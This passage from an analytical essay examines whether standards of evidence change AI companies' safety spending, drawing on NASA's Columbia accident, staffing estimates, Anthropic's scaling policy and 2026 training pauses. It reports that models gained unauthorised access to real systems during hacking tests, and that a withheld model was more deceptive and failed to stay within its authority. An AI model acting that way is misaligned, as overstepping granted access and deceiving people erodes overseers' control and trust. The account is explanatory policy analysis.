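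More numbers alone would probably not have helped. NASA kept a list of 4,222 component failures that could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. One of its databases recorded foam strikes only if someone had formally declared them anomalies, which hid how common they were. The Board criticised processes that produced "massive amounts of data and unwarranted consensus" but little effective communication.

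Accident investigations are limited as evidence about causes. The Board examined an organisation that had just failed, and it couldn't compare Columbia's last flight with an otherwise identical one on which managers had to prove it was safe. The Board documented well who had to prove what, but how much difference another standard would have made is a matter of judgement.

### How many people work on AI safety?

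Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, estimated in March 2026 that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was at most about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist commissioned the estimate after the companies declined to provide figures, and Mint republished the column.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It counted generously, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders rewarded for finding bugs through company programmes, and safety fellows on temporary contracts. But it could only find people whose work was visible online, and Mint acknowledges that Glass.ai probably missed some.

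OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, but again gave none of their own. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic objected that all its key teams worked on safety and that the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" the real number. The objection is reasonable, since the count might leave out an engineer who spends half their time on safety. But even if Glass.ai had missed half the safety staff, the share would still be under 7%.

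Headcount is also an incomplete measure of investment, because safety research needs computing power. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new team working on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Within a year, according to Mint, the team had dissolved and both its leaders had left. Outsiders can't tell from the promise how much computing power the team received.

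The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index, in which experts give AI companies letter grades. Much of the index grades practices, such as how a company assesses risks and what it discloses. Its section on current harms includes models' results on safety benchmarks and tests of their resistance to attacks, but these don't count harms in real use. A company could improve its overall grade by publishing a better plan even if its models failed as often as before. The grades also don't measure spending, since a company can write a good policy without giving anyone the resources to carry it out.

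None of these figures shows whether a standard of evidence changed what a company invested. To test that, researchers would need staffing figures from before and after the company adopted the standard. A single estimate from March 2026 is at best a baseline for later ones.

### What moved decisions in 2026?

Several decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI provide some indirect evidence, but most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies, which have good reasons to describe their motives favourably.

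| Decision | Likeliest main cause | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause (February) | Competition | Ambiguous tests and weak regulation also played a part |
| Anthropic moves engineers to security (from April) | Concern about models' hacking ability | The evidence is mostly a matter of timing |
| Anthropic pauses some training and testing (summer) | Incidents | Most of the paused training resumed within weeks |
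| OpenAI pauses some training (summer) | An incident | A capability limit also required stronger security |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Test results | Recent incidents may have made the company more cautious |

#### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. When it announced the third version on 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers. The company had activated these and other safeguards in May 2025.

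This is the most direct testimony that a standard changed investment at an AI company. The employee who led the rewrite also believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse without something like the old policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. But the employee was unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort.

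The evidence that triggered the work was inconclusive. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and the trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Anthropic introduced the safeguards as a precaution.

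At higher levels of capability, similar uncertainty weakened the case for a strict policy. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected and wrote that the science of evaluation couldn't provide definite answers. Its doubts made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. The company also cited a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth, and the need for safeguards it could not achieve alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers it currently impossible to protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and expects this to require help from the national security community.

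The two decisions differed mainly in how much the company would have to give up. It could introduce the first safeguards at what it calls a reasonable cost, whereas the later ones might have required it to stop while its competitors continued. The decision threshold for precautions would predict this difference.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund identify competition as the company's main justification for the changes. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. It therefore dropped the implied commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It also made protecting models from theft by states a recommendation for the whole industry, but kept the safeguards already in use.

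The analysis also points out a problem with tying expensive duties to a test result. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause. A strict standard can therefore make the evidence worse if the company that has to pay also interprets the tests.

The new policy requires Anthropic to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals. The company will grade itself on these goals but doesn't treat them as binding. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also have committed to minimum staffing or investment for them. Outsiders could check such a commitment more easily than a promise to be ambitious. Four more versions of the policy had followed by 8 July, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling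 Policy* (2026).

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change but came to see it more positively, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If they were right, dropping the old commitment changed less than the wording suggests. The commitment may still have kept people inside the company working on safeguards in the hope of avoiding a pause.

#### Pauses and transfers

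On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside company's misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking because the tests required it.

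Anthropic then stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and OODA Loop reports that some stayed paused until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring. The company told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

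Incidents seem to have changed these decisions after tests had failed to. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In response to the incident, it has added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking task with no legitimate solution. It might have found the problem earlier if it had already had that test.

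Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is more than Glass.ai's estimate of the company's entire safety staff, though the two categories only partly overlap. Axios reports that product teams stopped developing new features and that some researchers who normally train new models worked on safeguards and security.

Gizmodo reports that these transfers began in early April, and Fortune (2026) also dates their start to April, so they did not begin in response to the July disclosures. Around that time, Anthropic said that it wouldn't publicly release its Mythos model because of concerns about cybersecurity. Fear of the model's hacking ability most likely led the company to spend more on security before the incidents became public.

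The transfers displaced other work. Anthropic described the effort as "superseding other work (including research) where necessary". If some of that research concerned safety, the company may have replaced one kind of safety work with another. Each reassigned team also had to meet what Axios calls security exit criteria. Such a requirement ties staffing directly to evidence if the criteria are specific enough for a team to fail them.

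OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). According to Fortune, the company also introduced a monitoring tool that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

OpenAI paused work partly because of the incident and partly because it required its strictest security for work involving Astra, which it had determined might be critically capable at hacking. A significant number of training runs and tests stayed paused until staff moved them to more secure systems. The company prioritised moving safety and alignment work, which suggests that the new standard had delayed some of that work too.

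A pause is an investment in safety if it produces something that lasts, such as monitors that engineers build over two weeks. If the engineers work on other products instead, the pause only delays a risk. A developer that wanted credit for a pause could publish how many people worked on safeguards during it and what they finished.

#### The withheld release

OpenAI's choice not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test result changing a decision. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't meet OpenAI's bar for staying within its authority. Nobody outside the company had to show that it had caused harm, so the burden of proof was on the people who wanted to release it.

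The tests may not fully explain the decision. It came soon after the Hugging Face incident, when releasing a model that ignored its limits would have been especially embarrassing. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the extra revenue that a better model would have brought. The same test result might have had less influence if OpenAI had had nothing else to sell or if a competitor had just overtaken it.

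OpenAI did not give a number for its standard, so it could quietly lower the standard next time. This gives its staff less reason to invest in meeting it.

#### The role of law

Law seems to have influenced these decisions less directly than competition, incidents or tests, but it may have mattered more for disclosure. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's risk reports broadly match what companies have to report under California's SB 53 and what the European code of practice expects. A company that has to collect this information anyway can publish more of it with little extra effort.

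Testing requirements may not change behaviour unless a failed test has consequences. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a duty to fix deficiencies and clear rules about who is responsible for what. A proposed American law, which OpenAI supports, would require leading companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. If Bogen is right, the public would learn more about safety, but the law alone would not make companies spend more on it.

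### Do numbers starve work that nobody can measure?

Companies that demand numbers may neglect safety work that can't produce any yet. The multitask model predicts this when both kinds of work compete for the same people. This may have happened at Anthropic, whose old policy led it to concentrate on stopping thieves from copying its models, partly by limiting how much data could leave its systems. The employee who led the policy's rewrite worried that this had taken effort away from many small, unglamorous security improvements that would help against a wider range of threats.

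That is one person's impression, and someone who wanted a new policy would naturally notice the old one's faults. But it fits the theory quite well. The policy set a prominent goal, people worked towards it, and less prominent tasks may have suffered even though they served the same purpose.

Automated research could worsen the imbalance in investment between safety problems that can be scored and those that can't. Chen and colleagues' agents searched cheaply for ways to reduce ten known failures because a program could score every attempt. If a company can get quick results on scored problems for a few dollars an hour, a human researcher who spends a year on an unscored one will look expensive.

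The opposite worry is that safety work can't compete for money and people without numbers. A team that wants to launch a product can point to test scores, customers and revenue, while a safety team that can only say something might go wrong is in much the same position as NASA's engineers were when they asked for images.

Anthropic's old policy also supports this worry. It described one set of safeguards in detail, and the company mobilised several departments to build them. The next set was left largely undefined, and according to the same employee, the urgency disappeared because the goals seemed daunting and abstract. The comparison is useful because both sets come from one company and one policy. But the later safeguards were also much harder to achieve, so vagueness may not be the main reason the urgency disappeared.

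Both worries can be right at the same time. Suppose a company has 50 safety staff, half of whom do work that nobody can measure. It starts to require quantitative evidence, finds the results persuasive, and expands the safety staff to 80, but only a quarter of them now do unmeasurable work. Safety has gained 30 people, while the number doing unmeasurable work has fallen from 25 to 20.

The company could avoid this by reserving 25 places for unmeasured work. It would still have 55 people on measured work, more than twice as many as before. This is close to the arrangement that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports, because the reserved group would have a fixed budget and no benchmark to meet. It also resembles the minimum staffing that Williams and Freund suggest, although they don't propose a separate share for unmeasured work.

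A reserved share has weaknesses too. The company could count people who do little safety work toward the share, and the trouble Glass.ai had in counting safety staff shows how hard this would be to detect. Some of the research would also be useless. Managers could ask each team to explain what it hopes to learn and have outside researchers review the project, which would hold the work to a standard without requiring a score.

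The second worry seems better supported for how much a company invests in safety overall, and the first for how it divides that investment. Numbers gave Anthropic a reason to build safeguards and OpenAI a reason to hold back a model. I put little weight on either conclusion by itself, because each rests on a few decisions at two companies.

### The missing study

Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of evidence standards on AI companies' safety spending, or a systematic survey of the people who make these decisions. Former employees told Mint's columnist that they had rarely seen companies hold models back over safety concerns, but insider accounts can't replace such research, because neither people who resign in protest nor people who stay and write the policy are a representative sample.

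Researchers could compare safety staffing at companies before and after each company adopted a safety framework, using companies that adopted one later as the baseline. The companies would have to disclose their staffing for several years. Even then, a company that adopts a framework early may care more about safety, and might have hired the same people without the framework.

A randomised experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could write two versions of each proposal for safety work, one with a measured baseline and an expected improvement and the other with only a verbal description, and randomly choose which version a funding panel sees. If panels approved 30% of the verbal proposals and 50% of the numerical ones, about 90 proposals in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Including some projects for which no meaningful number exists would also show whether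 panels reject those more often when competing proposals include numbers.
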